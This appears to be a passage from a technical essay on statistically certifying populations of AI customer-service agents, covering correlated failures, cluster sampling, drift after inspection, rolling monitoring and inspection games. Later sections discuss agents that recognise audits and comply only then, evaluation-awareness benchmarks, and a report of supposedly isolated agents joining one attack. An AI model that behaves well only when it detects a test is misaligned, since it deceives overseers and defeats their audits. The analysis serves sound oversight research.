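In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that makes many items fail together. The customer-service agents might all rely on one identity-checking service. If that service breaks down one day in twenty, and the agents carry on without it, every agent fails on that day and none fails on the other nineteen.

In this example, a shared fault is active on 5% of days, independently from day to day, and makes every agent fail when it is active. An auditor who carries out all 59 inspections on one day has a 95% chance of finding no failures. The first inspection shows whether the fault is active that day, so the other 58 add no information. If the auditor instead inspects one agent on each of 59 days, the chance of finding no failures is 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

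In this example, a certificate that covers only the day of the audit is never wrong, because every agent complies on a good day and the first inspection on a bad day leads to a refusal to certify. The error comes from applying the certificate to days in general. If the service breaks down on slightly more than one day in twenty, average compliance over time is below 95%, but a one-day audit will still almost always end in a certificate.

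The evidence about this fault depends on the number of days inspected, so inspecting 1,000 agents a day would not help. If a breakdown usually lasts a week, neighbouring days are not independent either, and the auditor has to space the inspections further apart.

For a period that has already ended, the auditor can return to random selection. A year of 100,000 agents contains 36.5 million agent-days. If the operator's logs record how each agent behaved on each day, the auditor can draw 59 agent-days at random and, if all 59 are compliant, certify a minimum compliance rate for the whole year. Failures that affect every agent at once don't invalidate this result, because the year's record is fixed. The auditor can't extend the result to future agent-days, because they can't be sampled yet and conditions may change.

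The same difficulty arises with agents the operator has not yet deployed. Suppose the current agents use ten templates, each of which is either sound or makes all of its agents leak. The auditor has found all ten to be sound. If an eleventh client's agents use a new template, the relevant sample size for them is ten, however many agents the auditor inspected. Ten clean results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% among new templates. This bound assumes that the operator will write new templates in the same way as the old ones.

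### Inspecting agents in groups

If every client's system requires separate permission and setup, the auditor may prefer to choose six clients at random and inspect about ten agents at each, instead of drawing agents one by one. Survey statisticians call this cluster sampling. It weakens even a claim about today's population, because the auditor has randomly chosen only six clients, and one agent's result helps predict the results of others at the same client.

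The loss depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the members of a cluster are. It is 0 if agents of the same client are no more alike than any two agents, and 1 if all agents of a client share the same status. For clusters of m agents, the design effect, a term that Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of inspections by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 59 inspections provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The auditor can then certify a compliance rate of 0.05^(1/16), or about 83%, at 95% confidence, instead of a rate of 95%.

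To restore the 95/95 claim, the auditor needs about 220 inspections, ten at each of 22 clients. Inspecting only two agents per client lowers the design effect to 1.3, so about 78 inspections at 39 clients are enough. The second plan requires access to 17 more clients, so which plan is cheaper depends on how much it costs to set up that access.

These figures are approximations. The design effect describes how much clustering increases the variance of an estimated average, but a zero-failure certificate depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, which can differ between populations with the same correlation. Two populations, each with 95% compliance and a correlation of 0.3, show how much:

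- In the first, 15% of clients have a template that makes about a third of their agents leak, and the other clients have no failures. Ten inspections at each of six clients are all clean 39% of the time.
- In the second, 1.6% of clients have a template that makes every agent leak, and 3.5% of the other clients' agents leak for unrelated reasons. The same 60 inspections are all clean 11% of the time.

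The design effect implies 44%, so it is conservative in both cases. It is reasonable for planning, but an auditor should not certify 83% as an exact figure.

A sample with no failures also gives no estimate of the correlation, because every result is the same. The auditor has to take a value from earlier audits that did find failures. Researchers already calculate intraclass correlations for AI agents, though usually to measure how repeatable a test is. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), for example, ran each sampled question 64 times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that combining raw scores from several tasks inflates the correlation, because differences between the tasks then look like differences between the agents. It subtracts each task's average score before combining them.

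An extended version of the formula covers claims about the process that produces agents. Here the whole sample forms one cluster, and ρ is the average correlation between all pairs in it:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, 59 inspections are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, and no sample, however large, is equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. At a correlation of 1, any sample is equivalent to a single inspection, as in the one-day audit of the identity-checking fault. Brus accepts this formula for the parameters of a model but rejects it for a simple random sample from a fixed population. An auditor who applied it to an ordinary 95/95 certificate would therefore discount most of a valid sample for no reason.

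### Why copies of a model fail together

Agents built on the same model usually share other components too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists the base model, prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search, and points out that a change to any of them spreads to all the agents that use it. The paper assumes, but does not measure, a correlation close to one between failures in such a fleet, so a firm has to add up the agents' possible losses instead of expecting them to average out. This assumption is prudent for deciding how much money to set aside.

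*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers could cover AI agents, describes the same danger across companies. Three providers have 80% of the market, and a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. Each provider maintains several model families that fail in different ways, which reduces the danger somewhat.

The available measurements mostly compare different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same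 architecture, but so did accurate models that shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Studies of particular tasks have found similar patterns:

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions | Models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time |
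| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 568 forecasting questions | Errors of three leading models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people |

In the Colombian study, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Running half of the agents on another company's model may not reduce the risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, among its trading agents, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper recommends auditing correlation across whole populations of models as well as auditing each model separately. It leaves open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

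To use the design-effect formula, the auditor needs to know how often two agents of the same client both fail the standard, and none of these figures measures that directly. How often two models give the same answer when both are wrong does not show how often both are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also counts cases in which only one model errs, but it still concerns answers to exam questions. Copies of a single model are probably more alike than the models in these studies, although their separate memories and permissions make them less alike. Contact between agents can also produce joint failures. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined one attack.

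### When the test shares the fault

Random selection supports a claim about today's population only if the test is sound. The earlier formula for an imperfect test assumed that each inspection of a failing agent has an independent chance of exposing the failure. If all the failing agents share one fault and the auditor tests them with the same script, the script may expose the fault every time or never.

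If the misses are independent, inspecting 119 agents instead of 59 makes up for a test that detects only half of failures. If there is instead a 50% chance that the script is blind to the one fault that matters, the chance that a population with 95% compliance passes 59 inspections is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^59 = 0.52

and for 119 inspections it is still 50%. The auditor would gain far more from a second, differently designed script than from another 60 agents.

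Automated graders can make the same mistakes as the agents they grade. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade those of others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. An auditor should therefore avoid grading the agents with the model that runs them. A grader from another company is better, but capable models tend to share errors, so people should still check a random selection of the replies it passes.

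### How a long clean record can lower confidence

A Bayesian assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation. Salako and Zhao consider a safety system for a nuclear power station that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The assessor has a full prior for the failure rate, but only a rough belief about dependence, such as a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate with successes. The calculation again uses the worst prior that fits these beliefs.

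Under the usual assumption of independence, confidence rises towards certainty as clean tests accumulate. The conservative confidence figure starts out almost the same, then rises more slowly, peaks and falls to zero. Salako and Zhao prove that it does so whenever the assessor allows any chance that failures cluster. Allowing for a chance that failures alternate with successes makes no visible difference.

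A simplified calculation for the customer-service agents shows why more clean tests can be bad news. Before a one-day audit, an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The agents are good, and one inspection in 1,000 fails, independently of the others (80% probability).
- The agents are bad, and one inspection in ten fails, independently of the others (10%).
- The agents have a shared fault that makes every inspection fail on one day in ten (10%).

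| Clean inspections on one day | Probability that the agents are good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 59 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 6% |

The first 59 inspections nearly rule out the second possibility, so confidence rises. After that, a longer run without failures starts to look suspicious, because good agents would get through 5,000 inspections without a failure less than 1% of the time, while agents with the shared fault would do so on nine days out of ten. Salako and Zhao also mention more ordinary explanations, such as tests that are too easy or a grader that misses errors.

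Confidence falls to zero only under the assumption that even good agents sometimes fail. If they never failed, confidence in this example would level off at about 90%. Salako and Zhao report similar preliminary results, in which the conservative figure stays much closer to the usual one if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. They also assume a constant failure rate, so their model cannot represent an update that introduces a new fault.

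Spreading inspections over more days is more effective than increasing their number. If the shared fault occurs independently each day and the assessor inspects one agent a day, 59 inspections with no failures raise the probability that the agents are good from 80% to more than 99.9%.

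## Change after the inspection

The sample certificate described the customer-service agents at noon on 7 September. A customer who relies on it on 20 September assumes stationarity, meaning that the chance of failure has not changed since the inspection. This assumption may be false if the agents have changed, callers now ask for different things, or the operator has added or retired agents.

### What each kind of change voids

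| What changes | Example | What the auditor can no longer claim |
|---|---|---|
| The instances | A model update, a new tool, a month of accumulated memory | The agents on the register still meet the standard |
| Their inputs | A new trick spreads among callers | Agents that met the standard will rarely fail in use |
| The population | New clients join and old ones leave | The register lists the agents now running |

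An update to the shared model after the inspection can mean that every pass applies only to the old version. Checking the model's version number does not rule out other changes, because an agent's tools, memory and external services can change independently of the underlying model (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). For example, an agent that remembers its conversations changes slightly with each one.

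Whether new inputs affect an agent's compliance depends on the standard. If the standard consists of 40 scripted situations, an unchanged agent that passed them will still pass, though the scripts may no longer resemble what callers try. But if the standard requires an error rate below 1% in real interactions, new inputs can make an unchanged agent fail.

Changes in the population are the easiest to handle, because the auditor can work out the worst case. If the operator replaces 10,000 of the 100,000 certified agents with new ones, the worst case is that all the retired agents complied and none of the new ones do, which lowers the certified minimum from 95% to 85%. The auditor can recover most of the loss by inspecting 59 of the new agents. If all 59 pass, at least 9,500 of the new agents comply, and the minimum for the whole population is 94.5%, still at 95% confidence.

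### Two bounds on the later failure rate

If the inputs change but the agents respond to each kind of input as they did before, the auditor can use two inequalities to bound the share of interactions that fail.

Suppose each input belongs to exactly one type. Let aᵢ be the share of inputs of type i at inspection, bᵢ the share later, and fᵢ the chance that an input of this type causes a failure. The failure rate is the sum of aᵢ × fᵢ at inspection and the sum of bᵢ × fᵢ later.

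The total variation distance between the two mixes is the sum of the increases bᵢ − aᵢ over all the types that became more common. In the worst case, the inputs that became more common always cause failures and the ones they displaced never did. Therefore

later failure rate ≤ certified failure rate + total variation distance

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls the underlying inequality well known.

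The other bound uses w, the largest value of bᵢ/aᵢ for any type. No type's contribution to the failure rate can grow by more than a factor of w, so

later failure rate ≤ certified failure rate × w

Suppose some customers let their AI assistants contact the company, and the customer-service agents always skip the identity check for these callers. At the time of the audit, such calls make up 0.5% of conversations and cause all the failures. The auditor draws 299 conversations at random. The chance that none involves an AI assistant is 0.995^299, or 22%, and in that case the auditor correctly certifies a failure rate of at most 1%. If AI assistants later make 20% of the calls, the failure rate rises to 20%.

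The table compares this change with a harmless one, in which questions about order status grow from 40% to 70% of conversations. In both cases the other types shrink in proportion.

| Change in use | Total variation distance | w | First bound | Second bound | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants grow from 0.5% to 20% | 19.5 points | 40 | 20.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Order-status questions grow from 40% to 70% | 30 points | 1.75 | 31% | 1.75% | 0.25% |

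The first bound is better when a rare type becomes many times more common, and the second is better when common types swap frequencies. An auditor who knows both quantities can use whichever bound is smaller.

### Why w is hard to know in advance

Calculating w requires knowing how common each type was at the start, including types too rare to appear in the records. If 3,000 old conversations include no AI assistants, the rule of three puts their original share between zero and 0.1%. If AI assistants now make 2% of calls, w is at least 20 and may be infinite. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing research assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that it is known exactly.

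Broad categories can make both quantities look too small. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, programming grew from about 11% of the text processed in early 2025 to more than 50% late that year, according to *State of AI* (2026). The distance between the two mixes is therefore at least 39 points, and w is at least 4.5. But programming includes many kinds of request, and one that hardly existed in early 2025 could have grown a thousandfold.

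Attackers make prediction even harder. Once a trick works on one agent, people repeat it, so dangerous inputs become more common. Zhao warns that the risk from attackers who adapt to defences may not follow the pattern of ordinary use. The operator may do better to enforce a limit than to forecast one. If it transfers AI assistants to a person once they make up 1% of conversations, their share can at most double, regardless of outside changes.

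### Changes in deployed models

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such change. From 5 August 2025, a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts, which made the responses worse. A routine change on 29 August to how the company balanced traffic between servers increased the share of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

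Suppose a customer's standard had counted every misrouted request as a failure. An auditor who drew 299 requests in early August would have had a 9% chance of finding no failures, and could then have correctly certified a failure rate of at most 1%. By the end of the month the rate had briefly reached 16%. Here w was 20, although users had not changed what they asked.

The fault also affected users and platforms very unevenly. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, and about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor who tested through Google would almost certainly have missed the problem.

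Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two more faults, introduced on 25 and 26 August, produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. The company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

Similar trouble returned in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes:

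- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium instead of high reasoning effort by default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to keep its answers short.

The company's direct programming interface was unaffected, so testing the model there would have revealed none of this. A test that always started a new session would have missed the bug in idle sessions. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing before the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

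InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. These incidents involved quality rather than leaks of personal data, but an identity check could stop working in the same ways.

### Modelling the operating domain

An auditor needs a description of normal use to notice that use has changed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) begins with the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get 90.7%. The testers' figures differ from the customer's only because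 they used different mixes of cats and dogs.

Wiesbrock's method describes an operating domain, the range of conditions in which a system must work, as a set of classes with probabilities. His main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains. The modeller lists what can occur, such as tracks, signals and weather. He or she then divides each property into classes, such as sharp and gentle curves, and gives each class a probability based on statistics or expert opinion. The modeller also adds simple rules for dependencies, such as that high-speed lines have gentler curves, and an algorithm combines the probabilities and rules into one probability distribution. The tester then draws random combinations of classes and turns each into a concrete test by choosing exact values, such as a speed of 87 km/h from the class "fast".

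For the customer-service agents, the classes might cover the client, the request, the caller's language, who the caller claims to be and how long the session has been idle. The operator could get most of the probabilities from its logs.

Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. That may be unattainable for language, since Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Wiesbrock accepts that the ideal is hardly achievable in practice but argues that any approximation is better than none. He has so far applied the method only in an exploratory railway project, and a detailed comparison with conventional testing is still to come.

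His sample sizes are larger than the zero-failure rule requires because they also limit the chance of rejecting a good system. If the failure limit is 1%, the true failure rate is 0.5%, and each kind of error is allowed 5% of the time, his formula gives about 3,130 tests. A system with that 0.5% failure rate would pass the 299-test plan only 22% of the time.

A model of the domain also lets the auditor reuse old results when the mix changes, by giving each class its new weight. This works only if the tests covered every class, and a class with few tests can dominate the result. For example, in 1,000 conversations drawn before AI assistants became popular, about five would involve one. If none of those five failed, the failure rate for such conversations could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Once AI assistants account for 20% of conversations, they alone could produce an overall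 failure rate of 9%. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a few heavily weighted observations dominate the average and the effective sample size falls sharply.

The obvious response is to test more where use has grown. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the risk from a class by adding two to its number of clean tests and dividing its share of use by the total. If a class with eight clean tests grows from 0.5% to 20% of use, its estimated risk rises from 0.05% to 2%. Bringing the estimate back to 0.05% takes 390 more clean tests. The paper also considers how to lower the risk as far as possible with a fixed number of tests, which is more realistic for an auditor with a limited budget.

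The auditor can avoid depending on the mix of classes by certifying each class separately. If the failure rate is at most 1% in each class, it is at most 1% in any mix. A joint certificate for 20 classes takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 clean tests. After that, only inputs outside the 20 classes or a change of mix within a class could push the failure rate above 1%. The extra tests seem worthwhile where a few classes matter much more than the rest.

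None of these methods helps if the same input starts to produce a different result. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one set of requests to a virtual assistant, 6.25% of the evaluation data and 18.18% of the official test were outside the assistant's scope. When that share reached 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given were right. Reweighting with the exact new shares brought this back to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. But when the outcomes changed for the same requests, the inputs alone could not be used to correct the error, so the testers needed newly labelled examples.

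### Expiry, lapse and rolling samples

An expiry date suits gradual change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) analyses drift in which the total variation distance grows by at most a fixed amount per step. If an auditor knows that compliance falls by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, then certifying 98% compliance, which takes 149 clean inspections, supports a claim of 95% compliance for the next 30 days. Household meters may wear out at a fairly predictable rate, but software can fail completely the day after an audit. A 30-day expiry limits how long a customer relies on a false certificate, but not how far compliance can fall below the certified rate.

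A certificate that lapses on any update handles sudden changes only if someone recognises them as updates. The sample certificate lapses if the operator changes the model, the instructions or the permissions, but Anthropic's traffic change of 29 August 2025 was none of these. A clause covering every change would include it, but an operator that releases software daily would then need a daily audit, and agents with memory could not hold a certificate for longer than one conversation.

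Safety engineers have a similar difficulty when they rely on a product's service record to justify reusing it. For the two highest safety levels, Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote a recommendation of a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience and detailed records of even minor changes. Few AI products go two years without a major change. Zhao proposes a more practical arrangement, with a review date, a list of changes that require earlier reassessment, and light monitoring between full tests.

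For light monitoring, the auditor could inspect ten randomly chosen agents every day and keep a rolling sample of the last 100 results. If a single failure suspended the certificate, a population at 99% compliance would lose it every ten days on average. If the auditor instead suspended it when the last 100 results included five or more failures, the same population would meet that condition on about one day in 290.

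Now suppose compliance falls overnight from 99% to 90%. After four days, the rolling sample contains 60 results from before the drop, each with a 1% chance of failure, and 40 from after it, each with a 10% chance. The sample is still more likely than not to contain fewer than five failures.

| Days since the fall | New results in the sample | Chance of five or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 31% |
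| 4 | 40 | 49% |
| 5 | 50 | 65% |
| 7 | 70 | 87% |
| 10 | 100 | 98% |

The auditor therefore needs about four days to have an even chance of noticing, and a little over a week to be fairly sure. At 100 conversations a week each, the 10,000 failing agents complete about 570,000 conversations in the first four days. Under the same rule, an auditor would reach even odds in less than half a day with 100 inspections a day, and in about 40 days with one a day. An auditor who used the same 300 inspections a month for a single monthly audit would discover the fall after 15 days on average.

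Smaller changes take much longer to find. *Available Guardrails* reports that 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time.

The rolling sample is useful as an alarm, but it provides only weak evidence of compliance. It can contain four failures in 100 results without raising an alarm, and that many failures are compatible with a failure rate of 8.9%. On a day without an alarm, the auditor can therefore claim only that compliance is at least about 91%, at 95% confidence. That claim is about the average over the last ten days, not the agents running today, so the auditor still needs a full audit after every major change.

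More formal methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) does this by tracking the failure rate itself, so a harmless change in the inputs does not trigger the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human labour by using a small human-graded sample to correct an automated grader's bias. For example, if the grader flags 3% of the human-graded sample and people find failures in 5%, the correction is 2 percentage points. If the grader flags 4% of all conversations, the corrected estimate is then 6%.

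Both approaches raise an alarm when a lower limit on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original rate by more than a set tolerance. Averaging over the whole period can delay the alarm. After 100 days at a 1% failure rate, a jump to 10% takes 29 days to raise the average above 3%, even if the auditor records every failure. An auditor using such a method on a long-running population should restart the average regularly and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

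A change of grader can also look like a change in the agents. Before replacing the grader or revising its instructions, the auditor should have the new version regrade some stored inspections and compare the verdicts.

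## Instances that behave differently when inspected

Some agents may leak customer data in ordinary use but recognise an inspection and comply until it is over. This differs from drift after an audit, which happens whether or not anyone is watching.

Suppose a failing agent recognises an inspection with probability r and complies when it does, and the inspection exposes every failing agent that does not recognise it. The detection probability s is then 1 − r. A 95/95 certificate requires 598 clean inspections at r = 0.9, and no number of clean inspections is sufficient at r = 1.

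A clean sample cannot reveal r. The chance that n inspections are all clean is

(1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))^n

and this depends only on the product of the failure rate, 1 − p, and the chance of going unrecognised, 1 − r. If 5% of agents fail and none of them recognises an inspection, the product is 0.05. It is also 0.05 if half of the agents fail and they recognise nine inspections in ten. Fifty-nine clean inspections are equally likely in both populations.

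The usual remedies for an imperfect test don't work here. Inspecting each agent twice adds little, because an agent that recognised a script once will probably recognise it again. The 20 planted faults in the sample audit don't help either, since those agents leak whether or not anyone is inspecting them. The auditor would instead have to plant agents that behave well only under inspection. Researchers have begun to build models for studying evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise a test. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has a marker that labels this awareness prompt by prompt, and something like it might work here.

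### Cars and voting machines

The best-known case is the defeat device, software that runs a car's pollution controls properly only when it detects an emissions test. A regulator who tested every affected car in the laboratory would have passed them all. Measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road exposes the difference, because the software doesn't detect a test there.

*They may look and look, yet not see* (Stark and Xie, 2019) examines the same problem in ballot-marking devices, which are computers that print a voter's choices on paper. Auditors enter test votes and compare the printout with what they entered. If a fault altered votes at random in 1% of voting sessions, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of detecting it. But one machine handles only about 140 voters a day, so running 300 tests on it during an election would leave no time for voters. Running the same tests before the election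 would take about 25 hours.

Malicious software can alter only the voting sessions that auditors are unlikely to imitate in a test. Sessions differ in the votes cast, the language, the font size and the time the voter takes, among other things. Stark and Xie count about six million combinations under optimistic assumptions and 3.4 × 10^48 under more realistic ones. They conclude that auditors must choose the machine, time, votes and length of each test unpredictably. Setting aside particular machines for testing, or testing on a schedule, makes it easier to carry out what they call a "Dieselgate" type of attack, named after the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015.

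A 99% compliance rate would not be good enough for elections. Changing the votes on 1% of ballots can shift the margin by two percentage points in a contest that appears on every ballot. If the contest appears on only a tenth of the ballots, and 30% of those voters leave it blank, the shift can be nearly 29 points.

Election officials could instead watch how many voters reject their printout and start again. Stark and Xie calculate the turnout this would need if 7% of affected voters notice an error, 0.5% of voters normally start again, and officials accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real problem. A contest with a 1% margin would need 451,411 voters, but about half of American counties had fewer than 10,000 in 2020. An auditor who relied on complaints about the customer-service agents would probably do worse, since customers rarely find out that an agent has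 given their address to someone else.

In *Ballot-marking devices cannot ensure the will of the voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark prefer evidence that does not come from the suspect computer. If someone has altered the counting machine, people can still recount paper ballots by hand, but the recount is useful only if the paper shows what the voters chose.

### How well current models recognise a test

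*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers summarise the scores using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large developers scored higher than that developer's older ones. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for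 agentic tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model in that earlier study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

An AUROC is not a value of r, because a model can recognise more tests by lowering its threshold for classifying a conversation as a test, but it then also misclassifies more real conversations. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the scores for tests and for real use are normally distributed with equal variance.

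| AUROC | Real conversations mistaken for tests if r = 90% | If r = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 61% | 91% |
| 0.89 | 33% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 50% |

An agent that complied whenever it suspected a test would also comply in the many real conversations it mistook for tests, which would limit the harm but not remove it. At an AUROC of 0.89, such an agent could pass 90% of its inspections and still leak in two-thirds of real conversations.

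The models in this benchmark read finished records and answered a direct question about them. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use records depended on which model had written the replies. All the models rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural. A ranking of models by awareness can therefore change depending on which records are used.

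Developers also count how often a model remarks, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs on scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so an auditor who relied on them would have thought the newer model less aware. If those detection rates were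 values of r, a 95/95 certificate would need 67 inspections for the older model and 109 for the newer one.

Remarks about being tested are more informative when we compare how often they occur in tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model made such remarks about as often in its developer's safety tests as in response to prompts from deployment, except in tests that try to talk the model out of its rules. This suggests that most of the tests did not look especially artificial, but the report notes that the absence of a remark is not evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

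*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models, and in all six the classifiers could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But *Xeno-Interpretability* points to experiments suggesting that a model's ability to detect a test, its internal representation of the difference and any change in its behaviour can vary partly independently. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the internal representation did change behaviour relevant to safety. A model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no consequences, and an auditor would then refuse to certify a population that does well in real use.

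None of this work measures r for a deployed population, where r is the chance that an agent that fails in real use complies during an audit because it recognises the audit. Until someone measures it, an auditor could report the certified compliance rate for more than one value of r. Fifty-nine inspections with no failures certify 95% compliance if failing agents never recognise an inspection, and 90% if they recognise half of them.

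### What an inspection game solves for

The theory of inspecting parties who may try to avoid detection grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps to legal rules. The inspector wants first to deter violations and then to detect any that occur, as surely and as soon as possible. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the problem as an extension of hypothesis testing to data that the inspected party may have manipulated.

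Solving such a game means finding a plan for each side that neither can improve on, given the other's plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the case where an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods. Suppose an auditor can visit the operator of the customer-service agents once in twelve months, and the operator is tempted to save money by switching off the identity check for one month. The operator gains 1 from the saving and loses b if caught. If the auditor always visits in June, the operator will switch off the check in another month, such as July.

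In von Stengel's solution, the auditor comes in each of the first eleven months with probability 1/(b + 12) and otherwise in December. Cheating in any of those eleven months then has the same expected value to the operator:

1 − 1/(b + 12) − b/(b + 12) = 11/(b + 12)

This is 0.85 if the penalty equals the saving and 0.10 if the penalty is 100 times the saving. The operator's expected gain never quite reaches zero, because the operator sees the visit and knows that the remaining months are safe.

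The auditor does better by committing to the random schedule and announcing it (the probabilities, not the dates). In the solution, the operator gains equally from complying and from cheating while the visit is still to come, so a slightly higher chance of inspection would make compliance the better choice. Von Stengel shows that a committed inspector obtains legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain.

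An auditor who can afford it should therefore draw each month afresh, so that one visit gives no information about the next. If the chance of a visit is q, cheating gains 1 with probability 1 − q and costs b with probability q. It does not pay if

q > 1/(1 + b)

If the penalty for cheating is 99 times the saving, any chance of inspection above 1% is enough to deter it. Inspections this rare would provide very little statistical evidence of compliance. They work only if the operator knows about them, believes they are real and has something to lose.

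### Deterring an agent that can hide the evidence

An operator can lose a contract, but it is less obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper without peer review, start from the fact that the company training an agent writes its objective. The company can therefore choose the size of the penalty. In their model, rare random audits make authorised behaviour the best choice for every type of agent under three conditions:

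- Evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will follow.
- The company can make the penalty as large as necessary, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

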